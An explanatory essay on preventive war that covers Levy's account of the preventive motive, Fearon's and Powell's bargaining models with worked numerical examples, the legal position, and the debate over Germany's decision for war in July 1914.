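# Preventive war when a rival's new technology threatens a state's power or its regime

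## Preventive war, preemption and threats to a regime

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker against the same rival later. Suppose a government learns from its intelligence service that a neighbour will have a decisive new weapon in three years. The government would probably win a war today, though with heavy losses, but would probably lose one after the neighbour has the weapon. It could attack while it is still stronger. It could bargain, offering concessions in return for a promise to stop the programme or never to exploit the weapon. It could arm, perhaps by building the same weapon, or look for allies. Or it could wait, and hope that the programme fails or that the neighbour, once armed, wants nothing worth fighting over.

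Political scientists call the neighbour in this example the rising state and the worried government the declining state. The decline is relative, so a country that is growing richer and better armed still declines if its rival grows faster. A power shift is a change in each side's odds of winning a war. Historians have explained wars by such shifts since Thucydides, who traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Yet many power shifts pass without a war. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), points out that Britain did not fight the United States when American power overtook its own at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not use force to keep the Soviet Union or China from getting nuclear weapons. Levy's question is under what conditions a declining state attacks.

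### Preventive and preemptive attacks

Levy distinguished preventive from preemptive attack in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). A government preempts when it believes that existing enemy forces are about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. It acts preventively when it is looking years ahead, at forces its rival has yet to build. A preempting government would often prefer peace but thinks war is coming whatever it does, whereas a government acting preventively wants war now, in the sense that only enormous concessions would persuade it to hold off.

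Israel has launched both preemptive and preventive attacks. In 1967 it attacked Egyptian airfields while Egyptian troops were massing in the Sinai, which Levy classes as preemptive. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was still building. Scott Silverstone explains in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) that Israel feared the long-term consequences of a strategic balance that included Iraqi nuclear weapons. Israel was not responding to an imminent attack, so the raid was a preventive attack. That term covers any use of force or sabotage with a preventive motive, including a single strike that never grows into a war.

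Politicians distinguish the terms less carefully. In June 2002 President George W. Bush told graduates at West Point, the US military academy, that the country had to be ready for "preemptive" action against dictators seeking weapons of mass destruction. Silverstone objects that a war with Iraq on those grounds would be preventive, since American officials were worried about what Iraq might do with weapons it did not yet have. The choice of word matters because it is far easier for a government to justify attacking an enemy that is about to strike than one that may be dangerous in ten years.

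Some cases are also borderline. The less time a declining state has left, the more its position resembles that of a state expecting attack, and Levy considers the combination of preventive and preemptive motives particularly destabilising. Knowing who fired first does not settle which kind of war it was. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, insisted that the army let Russia mobilise before Germany moved, because he was concerned about the reaction in England and believed the Social Democrats at home would vote to fund only a defensive war. A government can therefore want a preventive war and arrange for its rival to start it. It can also start a war of conquest and call it preventive. To tell these cases apart, historians need evidence of what leaders said to one another before the decision.

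### Levy's account of the preventive motive

Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy, and is wary of "preventive war" as a type of war, because the label builds a cause into the name of the thing the historian is trying to explain, and most wars have several causes. He can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. Calling a war preventive because the motive was necessary would still mislead if other conditions were necessary too. His example is Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956. Czech arms sales to Egypt the year before had alarmed Israeli leaders, but they also believed that a second round of war with Egypt was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms from France or the United States. Levy still uses "preventive war" as a convenient term for a strategy, or for a war whose primary cause was the preventive motive.

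Levy also defines preventive war narrowly, as the use of military force in response to an adverse shift in military power. Jonathan Renshon's broader definition includes action against a loss of status or prestige, and the historian Paul Schroeder's includes wars to rescue an international order that seems to be breaking down. Levy argues that such definitions group too many different causes together, which makes it harder to find out which of them led to war.

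In the 1987 article Levy makes the strength of the motive depend on four expectations held by the declining state's leaders:

1. How fast their state is declining. Leaders seldom know how far a rival will rise, so they may read the speed of the rise as a sign of where it will end. A fast shift also leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation.
2. How inferior their state will be later. A wider gap means larger concessions in every future dispute. The rival need not overtake the declining state for the motive to arise, since a later victory that is less certain and more expensive is also worth avoiding.
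3. How likely a later war is. If leaders think war is bound to come, they have only its date to choose. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, argued in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that sooner was better.
4. How likely they are to win now at an acceptable cost. Weak states seldom attack stronger ones for preventive reasons because they expect to lose. A state with an overwhelming lead has little motive either, since its rival is not yet a danger.

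The government with three years to spare fears a fast and large decline, and it expects to win today. It has not settled the third point, whether a later war is likely. If the neighbour has no territorial claim and no old quarrel with it, an attack would mean a certain war now to avoid an improbable one later. It also matters whether the government expects its decline to last. In the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's gains in relative strength to be temporary, and Levy treats that belief as the critical factor behind the British policy of appeasement. If the attack is a single raid, the planners must ask whether it would destroy the programme, how the victim would respond, and how soon it could rebuild. If the rival can rebuild within a few years, the raid may not be worth its risks.

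A declining state can also build up its own forces, revive its economy, use covert action or look for allies, and Levy expects the preventive motive to weaken where these alternatives look promising. When there are several great powers rather than two, allies are easier to find, and an attacker also risks weakening itself to the benefit of a third state. But Levy doubts that great powers will stake their long-term safety on alliances, which tend to be short-lived and to depend on other countries' domestic politics. Accommodating the rising state runs into what theorists call a commitment problem. A deal may suit both sides today, but the rising state will later gain by breaking it, and nobody can stop it.

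Leaders do not weigh these considerations neutrally. In psychological experiments that Levy cites, people usually chose to gamble rather than accept a certain loss, even though the gamble was worse on average, typically by 20 to 30 per cent. Leaders who see decline as a certain loss may similarly gamble on war, and Levy gives Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a good example. The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought such gambles uncharacteristic of politicians, who suffer the consequences of a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. Bismarck, who several times blocked his generals' demands for preventive war, compared it to suicide for fear of death. After he left office in 1890, the German military gradually became dominant.

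Some scholars argue that democracies do not fight preventive wars at all. Levy finds that too strong, though he thinks it plausible that democracies are more constrained. The American debate over Iraq supports both views. Silverstone found that members of Congress who opposed the war most often objected to attacking without an imminent threat. Even so, 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House voted to authorise force.

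Most of these ideas remain hypotheses. Levy describes the literature as a collection of separate propositions with little theory connecting them. In 2011 he wrote that the question of which kinds of power shift frighten states most was still unexplored.

### What a government may fear for

A government that fears decline fears losing something specific, such as the state's territory and independence. Israeli leaders have long argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would threaten their country's existence, and they point to decades of Iranian calls for its destruction.

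A rival's new technology may instead threaten a state's influence abroad. Iraq in 2003 could not have conquered the United States or challenged it as a world power. But American officials had argued since the Gulf War of 1991 that a nuclear-armed Iraq could threaten to retaliate against American troops and allies, which would make it far more dangerous for the United States to use its power in the Gulf. This argument did not depend on a threat to American cities.

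Rulers may also fear for their own hold on power. The textbook chapter *Regime Security* defines its subject as the condition in which governing elites are secure from violent challenges to their rule. Rulers can also lose control without violence, so the broader concern is domestic regime control, meaning a government's ability to stay in power and govern its own population. A regime threat is a danger to that control from another state's example, subversion or capabilities. *Threats and Threat Perceptions Persian Gulf Region*, from the Middle East Policy Council, distinguishes Gulf governments' concerns about their neighbours' military strength from their concerns about foreign threats to the ruling elite's domestic security.

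Some governments openly rank regime security first. China's 2025 white paper on national security calls "political security" the fundamental task, according to the English summary published by China Daily (2025). A blunter passage in the Chinese text, translated by the campaign group International Campaign for Tibet in *CCP regime dominance at the core of China's national security*, defines the core of political security as "the security of the regime and the security of the system", above all the Communist Party's ruling position. *Regional Security in the Third World* (1986) had already argued that in many poorer states "security" often means security for the prevailing regime, which may have a narrow base.

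A state and its regime usually fall together when a foreign army conquers the country, but otherwise one can be harmed without the other. A revolution may remove every minister and leave the borders unchanged, and a ruler may give up territory or influence to stay in office. A rival can therefore endanger a neighboring regime without gaining military power, if its example or its money stirs up the population there. On Levy's narrow definition, a war fought purely to stop that would not be preventive, because military power has not shifted. In practice, leaders often fear both unrest at home and a shift in military power. Levy describes revolutionary France in 1792 as a threat both to the internal stability of the other great powers and to their military superiority, and he counts leaders' political insecurity at home among the factors that can strengthen the preventive motive.

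A ruler's claim that a foreign state threatens the regime needs checking, because a foreign enemy is a more convenient explanation for insecurity than problems at home. *Regime Security* traces the insecurity of regimes in the developing world mostly to internal causes, particularly their failure to provide security for the whole population.

### Why a new technology makes the choice harder

A technological transition is a period in which a new technology may change relative power faster than states can adjust. Most measures of national power, such as the size of armies, economies and populations, change slowly. Levy notes that preventive motives have often followed sudden shifts, such as Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway, which worried Japan in 1904, the Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955, and the Iraqi nuclear programme. Standard statistical indicators do not adequately capture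 any of these. A sudden shift also leaves less time for responses other than attack.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty. A foreign attaché can watch a railway advance or count the ships in a harbour much more easily than he can follow progress in a laboratory, and the same building may serve peaceful and military ends. Before Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq had accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council recorded the International Atomic Energy Agency's testimony that its safeguards there had worked satisfactorily. Israel attacked despite the inspections because it feared what Iraq might do later.

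Even a government with perfect intelligence about a new weapon may not know how much the weapon would matter in a war. States disagree even about the value of familiar forces. In the mid-1930s, France chiefly feared the German army, while Britain feared German air power. Levy suggests that faulty assessments can lead each of two rivals to believe that it is the one in decline. This perhaps happened before the Franco-Prussian War, when France feared a rising Prussia and Prussia worried about French army reforms. Such mistakes are easier to make with an untested technology. In the opening example, "three years" and "decisive" are therefore the least reliable parts of the intelligence report. Doubt about them is a reason to wait, since the weapon may disappoint, but a frightened cabinet may see it as a reason to hurry, since the weapon may come sooner or prove worse than expected.

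### The legal position

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, unless the Security Council authorises it or the state is defending itself after an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers accept that self-defence may begin when an attack is imminent. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) traces that view to the *Caroline* case of 1837, which the American secretary of state Daniel Webster used to argue for a right to act when the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". The International Court of Justice has avoided ruling on imminent attacks, but in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence and described the security needs behind Uganda's operation as "essentially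 preventative". The same judgment confirms that no state may foment or finance the violent overthrow of another's regime, but this rule does not protect rulers from the appeal of a rival's example. When Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor, the Security Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, and its voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. Governments were more forgiving after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports that international lawyers broadly agreed the operation went beyond self-defence, yet Canada and Australia supported it within hours and Germany declined to judge its legality. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, concludes that the law on when self-defence may begin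 is still changing, especially where weapons of mass destruction are involved. Most lawyers still hold that a state may not attack alone to stop a threat that is years away, but a government planning such an attack can no longer assume that its allies will condemn it.

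## Why states cannot bargain their way out of a shift in power

A preventive war kills people and destroys property that the two governments could have divided between them, and both know this before they start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats this waste as the central puzzle about war, because both sides would have been better off accepting the division of territory or influence that the war produces without fighting. A good chance of victory is therefore not enough to explain a war. Neither is fear of a rival's growth, since the rival has every reason to make concessions to a government that is about to attack it. A historian also has to find out what prevented the two governments from reaching a deal.

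### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. They can keep any split they agree on, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so neither will accept less than that. Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting, and the set of these splits is called the bargaining range.

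Let p be the chance that state A wins a war against state B, and let cA and cB be their costs of war, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting. B prefers to fight only if A's share is above p + cB. The bargaining range lies between these two points, so its width is the sum of the two costs. A change in military strength moves the range without closing it. If A is almost certain to win, for example, it can get almost everything by negotiation. Because costs are relative to the prize, the same casualties are a low cost when a state's survival is at stake and a high cost in a quarrel over fishing rights.

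The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, because the two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction. States don't do this because the loser could reject the outcome and fight anyway.

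Rational governments can still fail to find a settlement within the range, because each may know things about its own forces that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. If both players in the $100 game are sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split will satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Fearon notes, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not easily correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

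Powell argues that misunderstandings of this kind cannot account for every war. In the usual models of such misunderstandings, a government that knew what its rival would settle for would always concede it, because fighting would be worse. But in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". A commitment problem can lead to war even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

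### How an expected shift removes every deal

Fearon models preventive war as repeated bargaining between a rising state and a declining one over a prize that renews itself each period, such as the revenue of a disputed province. In every period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and rises to p₂ in all later ones. The declining state's cost of war is c. Both states weight the next period by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

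Suppose that the prize is 1 per period and that δ is 0.9, so that a prize received next period is worth 0.9 today. The whole stream (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) is then worth 10. Let c be 1.5, and let the rising state's chance of winning jump from 0.3 to 0.8. The declining state can work backwards from the second period:

1. In the second period it would win a war with probability 0.2. Fighting then would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1.5 = 0.5.
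2. The rising state will therefore offer it only 0.05 per period, which is also worth 0.5 in total, and keep 0.95.
3. In the first period it would still win with probability 0.7. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1.5 = 5.5.
4. The most that the rising state can offer it in the first period is the entire prize, worth 1. After that it can expect only 0.05 per period, worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 today. The best available peace is worth 1.45.

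So the declining state attacks, even though better outcomes exist for both. A contract that gave the rising state 0.4 of the prize in every period would be worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rising state. If war also costs the rising state 1.5, fighting in the first period is worth only 1.5 to it, so both states would prefer the contract to war if it could be enforced. But from the second period the rising state could demand 0.95, and no court or world government could hold it to 0.4. The declining state knows this, so it rejects the contract.

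In general terms, the declining state attacks when

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − δc.

The left side is the value of war now and the right side is the value of the best peace. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.015. With these costs, the declining state would tolerate a jump to at most 0.35.

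In this model, the two states agree about the odds at every stage, neither has hidden aims, and the rising state never plans to attack. Fearon concludes that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than a later war. He cites Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had then conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard with a country that depended on that oil. This modifies one of Levy's four considerations, the likelihood of a later war. Leaders who expect no later war may still have a motive to attack if they expect the rival to make demands they could not refuse.

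The declining state also has a commitment problem. Its threat to fight in the second period rather than accept 0.05 is hard to believe, because war would then be worth no more to it than the offer. If it could bind itself to fight, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to fight in the first period.

Fearon uses the crisis of 1914 to illustrate the lack of an enforceable agreement. Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and destabilize the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise was not worth proposing because everyone could see that it was unenforceable. Fearon does not blame the war on this problem alone, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But he thinks their fear of Russian growth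 made them much more willing to risk a war.

### The speed of the shift and the cost of war

The outcome depends heavily on how fast power shifts and how costly war is. The cases below vary these numbers, but in each one the rising state's chance of winning starts at 0.3 and δ is 0.9.

| Rising state's later chance of winning | Cost of war to the declining state | Value of war now | Best peace | Result |
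|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.45 | Attack |
| Rises to 0.34 and stops | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.59 | Deal |
| Rises to 0.8 in steps of 0.04 per period | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.59 | A deal in every period |
| Jumps to 0.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 | At least 1 | Deal |

If the rise stops at 0.34, war in the second period would still be worth 5.1 to the declining state, so it can count on getting that much in peace. If it also gets the whole prize in the first period, its total is 1 + 0.9 × 5.1 = 5.59, slightly more than it would get from war now, so the rising state can keep 0.09 of that first prize.

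The same calculation applies at every step of the long rise. Each step of 0.04 reduces the value of war to the declining state by 0.4, and the rising state can make up the loss out of the current prize. The rising state's demands grow from 0.09 in the first period to 0.95 once the rise is over. By then the declining state is as weak as it would be after a sudden jump, but it has received compensation along the way. A sudden jump is dangerous because the rising state would have to provide all of that compensation at once, out of a single period's prize.

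A high cost of war removes the incentive to attack in a different way. With c at 6.5, fighting now is worth only 7 − 6.5 = 0.5. The declining state can get 1 by accepting the first prize, and its later shares cannot fall below zero, so it prefers peace even if it receives nothing afterwards. Fearon's inequality would wrongly predict an attack here, because it assumes that the declining state can still gain something by threatening war in the second period, which in the example is true only while c is below 2. A direct comparison of war and peace shows that the declining state does better by attacking whenever c is below 6, which is 60 per cent of everything at stake. A rising state that can already do enormous damage to an attacker is therefore safer than one that cannot, even if both are about to make the same leap in power.

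### Powell's general condition

Powell shows that the same logic applies well beyond preventive war. Two actors are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to secure an expected share, though this destroys part of the whole, and the amounts they could secure change over time. He finds this structure in studies of coups and prolonged civil wars, and he treats the advantage of striking first as another case of it. Fighting breaks out when the per-period shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total value of the benefits minus what the two sides could secure for themselves by fighting now. In symbols,

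δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)],

where M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states could secure by force, t is the current period and V is the total.

In the worked example, suppose again that war would also cost the rising state 1.5. By fighting, it could secure 1.5 now and 6.5 in the next period, so the shift is 0.9 × 6.5 − 1.5 = 4.35. The surplus is 10 − (1.5 + 5.5) = 3. The shift exceeds the surplus, so the states go to war.

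This condition is harder to meet than Fearon's. In Fearon's model the rising state always dictates the terms, but Powell allows it to promise to give up everything beyond what it could take by force. On that assumption, the best peace in the example is worth 4.15 to the declining state instead of 1.45, and the declining state would tolerate a rise to 0.65 instead of 0.35. How large a shift must be to cause war therefore depends heavily on how hard the rising state will bargain later, and the declining state may have little evidence about that.

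Powell also gives a simpler version for very patient states. If war permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d) in one period. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the jump has to be more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, no jump is large enough.

A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, and Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. In later work he found that two states need not fight over such territory if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, since they can keep trading small pieces. Bargaining can break down when a single concession changes those odds abruptly, as in Powell's examples of a mountain pass and a river.

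### Slow, long-term shifts

Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, though perhaps only after a delay. This result links the bargaining models to power transition theory, an older school that studies long-term changes such as industrial growth.

The worked example supports the same caution if the states care more about the future. With δ raised from 0.9 to 0.99, the whole stream is worth 100, and raising the cost of war to 15 keeps it in proportion. War now is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to the declining state. After one step of 0.04 it would be worth 51, and the rising state can still offer only one period's prize in compensation. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.99 × 51, or about 51.5, so the declining state attacks. Whether a shift counts as slow depends on how much the rising state can hand over before the next step and on how far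 ahead the two governments look.

Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, find another way that slow shifts can lead to war. In their model, the rising state gains power only by paying for arms at every step. A war now would spare it that expense, so the declining state must make extra concessions to keep the peace for as long as the arming continues. If enough steps remain, these concessions add up to more than the cost of fighting at once.

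Under the same conditions, though, they find a peaceful alternative they call a grand bargain. The declining state immediately offers a generous share and repeats the offer as long as the rising state stops arming. If the rising state arms again, the declining state goes to war. This threat is credible because so many steps are still to come. Their main case is the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895. As new railways began to let Russia move large armies into the region, British leaders sought a lasting settlement, and the convention of 1907 covered Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran together. The model no longer supports a deal if a state's power grows quickly whether or not it chooses to arm.

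Statistical studies give the theory only weak support. It is hard to test because it concerns the shifts in power that leaders expect, while most data record the shifts that happened. Bell and Johnson therefore modelled those expectations in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). Frendem and colleagues report that expected shifts predict conflict but explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in it. Many rapid rises, including that of the United States, have passed without war, and the theory's simplifying assumptions suggest some of the reasons.

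### Testing the premises

The model treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests, but a leader may enjoy the gains from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon considers this very important in practice but leaves it out of his analysis. Powell sketches what happens when two factions compete for control of a state and victory in war would help the governing faction stay in office. Suppose the state would win with probability 0.7 and that war destroys a tenth of the prize. The faction in office takes 80 per cent of whatever the state gets, and the other takes the rest. The governing faction has a 40 per cent chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. On average it can then expect 44 per cent of the state's gains in peace and 74 per cent after a victory. War is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.47 of the prize,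 to the faction. Peace would be worth only 0.44, even if the rival surrendered the entire prize. The faction therefore chooses war, although the state as a whole would do better with a settlement and the balance of power between the two states has not changed. The opposition could in principle prevent the war by promising the government a larger share after it leaves office, but nobody could enforce that promise either.

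**Known odds.** In Fearon's model, both sides know exactly how large the shift will be. Bas and Schub's *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017) instead assumes that states must estimate its size from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than models that ignore this uncertainty predict. The uncertainty has to be considerable before it prevents war, however. Suppose the rise to 0.8 in the worked example depends on a research programme that may fail, leaving the odds at 0.3 permanently. If the declining state has to decide before it learns the result, attacking is still the better choice whenever the programme's chance of success is above 10 per cent.

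In Fearon's model, the winner of a war takes everything for ever, which makes victory look very attractive. If a defeated rival instead rebuilds after four periods and then takes 0.95 of the prize, as it would have done without the war, attacking is worth about 1.14 in the example, less than the 1.45 available in peace. If the rival rebuilds after five periods, attacking is worth about 1.57 and is again the better choice.

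If victory were permanent, the winner could also stop paying to deter its rival. Powell shows that a state may choose war for this reason even when power is not shifting, if the cost of deterrence year after year exceeds the expected cost of eliminating the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower feared that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

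No world government can make a rising state keep its word, but lenders may partly solve this problem. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang point out in *War with Sovereign Debt* that a rising state is short of cash now but will have more later. In the worked example, it must offer another 4.05 to match the value of war to the declining state, while its later share of the prize is worth 8.55 today. If it could borrow 4.05 and hand the money over at once, there would be no war, and it would still keep 4.5 after repaying the loan. The declining state would already have the money, so the lenders would be the ones who had to trust the rising state. The model assumes that a state repays whenever it can, which Krainin and colleagues defend by arguing that a state that defaulted would lose access to credit.

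Loans also work badly for the shifts that a new technology might produce. A lender gets nothing back if the rise never happens, so an unlikely but extreme shift is harder to finance than a likely, moderate one of the same expected size. Krainin and colleagues give the example of a nuclear weapons programme, which has a low chance of success in any one period but would change the balance of power drastically if it succeeded. High interest rates also make war more likely, because they make borrowing too expensive.

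**A rise that nobody can slow.** Fearon's and Powell's models both take the shift as given, yet the rising state has a strong interest in limiting it. In the example, a rising state that could hold its later chance of winning to 0.35 would get a peace worth 4.5, against 1.5 from being attacked. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models this possibility by letting states negotiate over the means of winning a war as well as over the prize. Chadefaux proves that when they can do so freely they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift, and finds many such deals in history. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their navies and destroyed 15 finished ships and 11 unfinished ones. Austria's minister Kaunitz had declared that it could not sit by while Russia's victories over Turkey destroyed the balance of power, and in 1772 Austria took a share of Poland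 to make up for them. In 1951 France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries, both essential to making war, under a common authority.

These negotiations can fail for several reasons:

- The source of power may be impossible to hand over. A state can scrap warships, but it cannot transfer its soldiers' experience or unlearn what its engineers know. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such qualities win wars only in combination with material resources, and states can limit those.
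- The source of power may come in one large piece. A state's first nuclear weapon changes the odds abruptly. It may then have no way to give up just enough strength to satisfy its rival without exposing itself.
- The source of power may also be the source of the country's prosperity. Chadefaux doubts that China would reduce its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours.
- The rising state may care less about the future than the declining state does. The declining state then wants a large concession now to protect itself later, and the rising state is unwilling to give up so much of what it has today.

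A new technology could raise the first three of these difficulties at once if it depended mainly on knowledge, gave its full advantage only once it worked, and was expected to bring large civilian benefits.

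## Wars against rivals that were growing stronger

Building railways, reforming an army and buying arms take months or years and are hard to hide. In the bargaining models, such slow growth is usually less dangerous than a sudden increase in power. Germany nevertheless went to war in 1914, when Russia was visibly growing stronger, and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, a year after Egypt bought a large quantity of Czech arms. Other governments in similar positions did not go to war.

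### Germany in July 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, because the two had been allies for twenty years. The Schlieffen Plan sent almost the whole German army against France first and left the eastern provinces nearly undefended. Moran (2002), in *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914*, explains that this depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Every improvement in the Russian railways left Germany less time to defeat France, and Moltke expected them to be good enough to ruin the plan within two or three years. Levy notes that German generals were confident they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer win on two fronts. Although Russia's strength grew gradually, the plan would go from workable to useless fairly suddenly. If Germany needed six weeks to defeat France, the plan would fail once a Russian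 army could attack in strength after five.

Moltke made his argument for an early war at a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912. Admiral von Müller, in the diary entry *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, noted that Moltke did not go on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France, and that the meeting had "almost no results". The historian Fritz Fischer later argued that Germany's leaders decided on war that day and spent the next year and a half preparing for it. In the main essay of *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg points out that virtually all historians have abandoned this claim, and that in 1988 Fischer denied ever having made it.

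By the spring of 1914 Moltke was more insistent. He told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany was still "more or less a match" for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, he advised Jagow to seize any opportunity to start a war. At the beginning of June, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg discussed the preventive war many officers were demanding. He was speaking to the Bavarian envoy, Count Lerchenfeld, whose letters appear in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*, edited by Dirr (1925). Bethmann agreed that the best moment had already passed, in 1905, but said that the Kaiser had never waged a preventive war and never would.

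On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. When the German ambassador in Vienna reported that he was urging caution, the Kaiser wrote "Now or never!" on the dispatch. The Kaiser was writing about Serbia, so his note does not prove that he wanted to fight Russia. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary if Russia came to Serbia's aid. According to Trachtenberg, most historians now accept that German leaders at first thought the war could stay local, and one record of a meeting on 5 July shows them agreeing that Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. Moran, however, thinks Russia was certain to intervene and that nobody in Berlin seriously expected it to back down. In his view, Germany wanted a local confrontation that would break the Franco-Russian alliance, and accepted the risk of a continental war to get it.

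On 31 July, the day Germany sent Russia an ultimatum, Lerchenfeld wrote to Munich that Moltke had said months earlier that such a good military moment would not return in the foreseeable future. Moltke's reasons were Germany's howitzers, its better rifle, and the poor training of French troops after changes to their military service. None of these concerns Russian railways. Moltke evidently had two reasons to fight soon, a present advantage and a future danger.

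Bethmann admitted in February 1918, after leaving office, that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. Trachtenberg thinks it almost impossible to deny that such reasoning influenced German policy. But Bethmann spoke with hindsight and had an obvious reason to share the blame with the generals.

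Some historians deny that Germany sought a preventive war in July 1914. Hew Strachan maintains that Moltke's ideas about preventive war played no role, and Thomas Otte argues that Bethmann was trying to keep the Austro-Serbian war local. Bethmann's conduct at the end of July gives them some support. He told Lerchenfeld that he had warned Vienna in the strongest terms that Germany would not let Austria-Hungary's Balkan policy drag it along. He added that he still hoped for peace if Vienna accepted mediation. He also said that it was important to put Russia in the wrong, which would have suited him whether he was trying to prevent a war or preparing for one. Meanwhile Moltke, in the memorandum *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, was pressing him to mobilise against Russia. Much of that pressure came from the race to mobilise first, which would have existed even if Russia had not been getting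 stronger.

These documents show that Moltke wanted a war before Russia was ready and that the chancellor, Bethmann, knew the argument, but not that Bethmann set out to start one. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, concludes that German leaders consciously risked war to improve a deteriorating position, which fits the evidence better than a planned war or an accident. Fear of Russia cannot explain the whole crisis. Austria-Hungary had its own reasons to fear Serbia, and Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, describes how the German-centred account has eroded.

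Trachtenberg argues that Germany's enemies reasoned the same way. General de Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, told his government at the end of July that France would "never find a better occasion". The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred to keep the peace and accepted war only when they thought it was days away, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. The historian Stephen Schuker adds that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to officers, who had little political power.

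Schuker also doubts there was anything to prevent, since the Germans had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, finds German fears reasonable. They disagree partly about what Germany stood to lose. Moran thinks the generals feared losing the ability to take the offensive, and with it Germany's freedom of action, rather than a Russian invasion. This is close to Fearon's view that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later.

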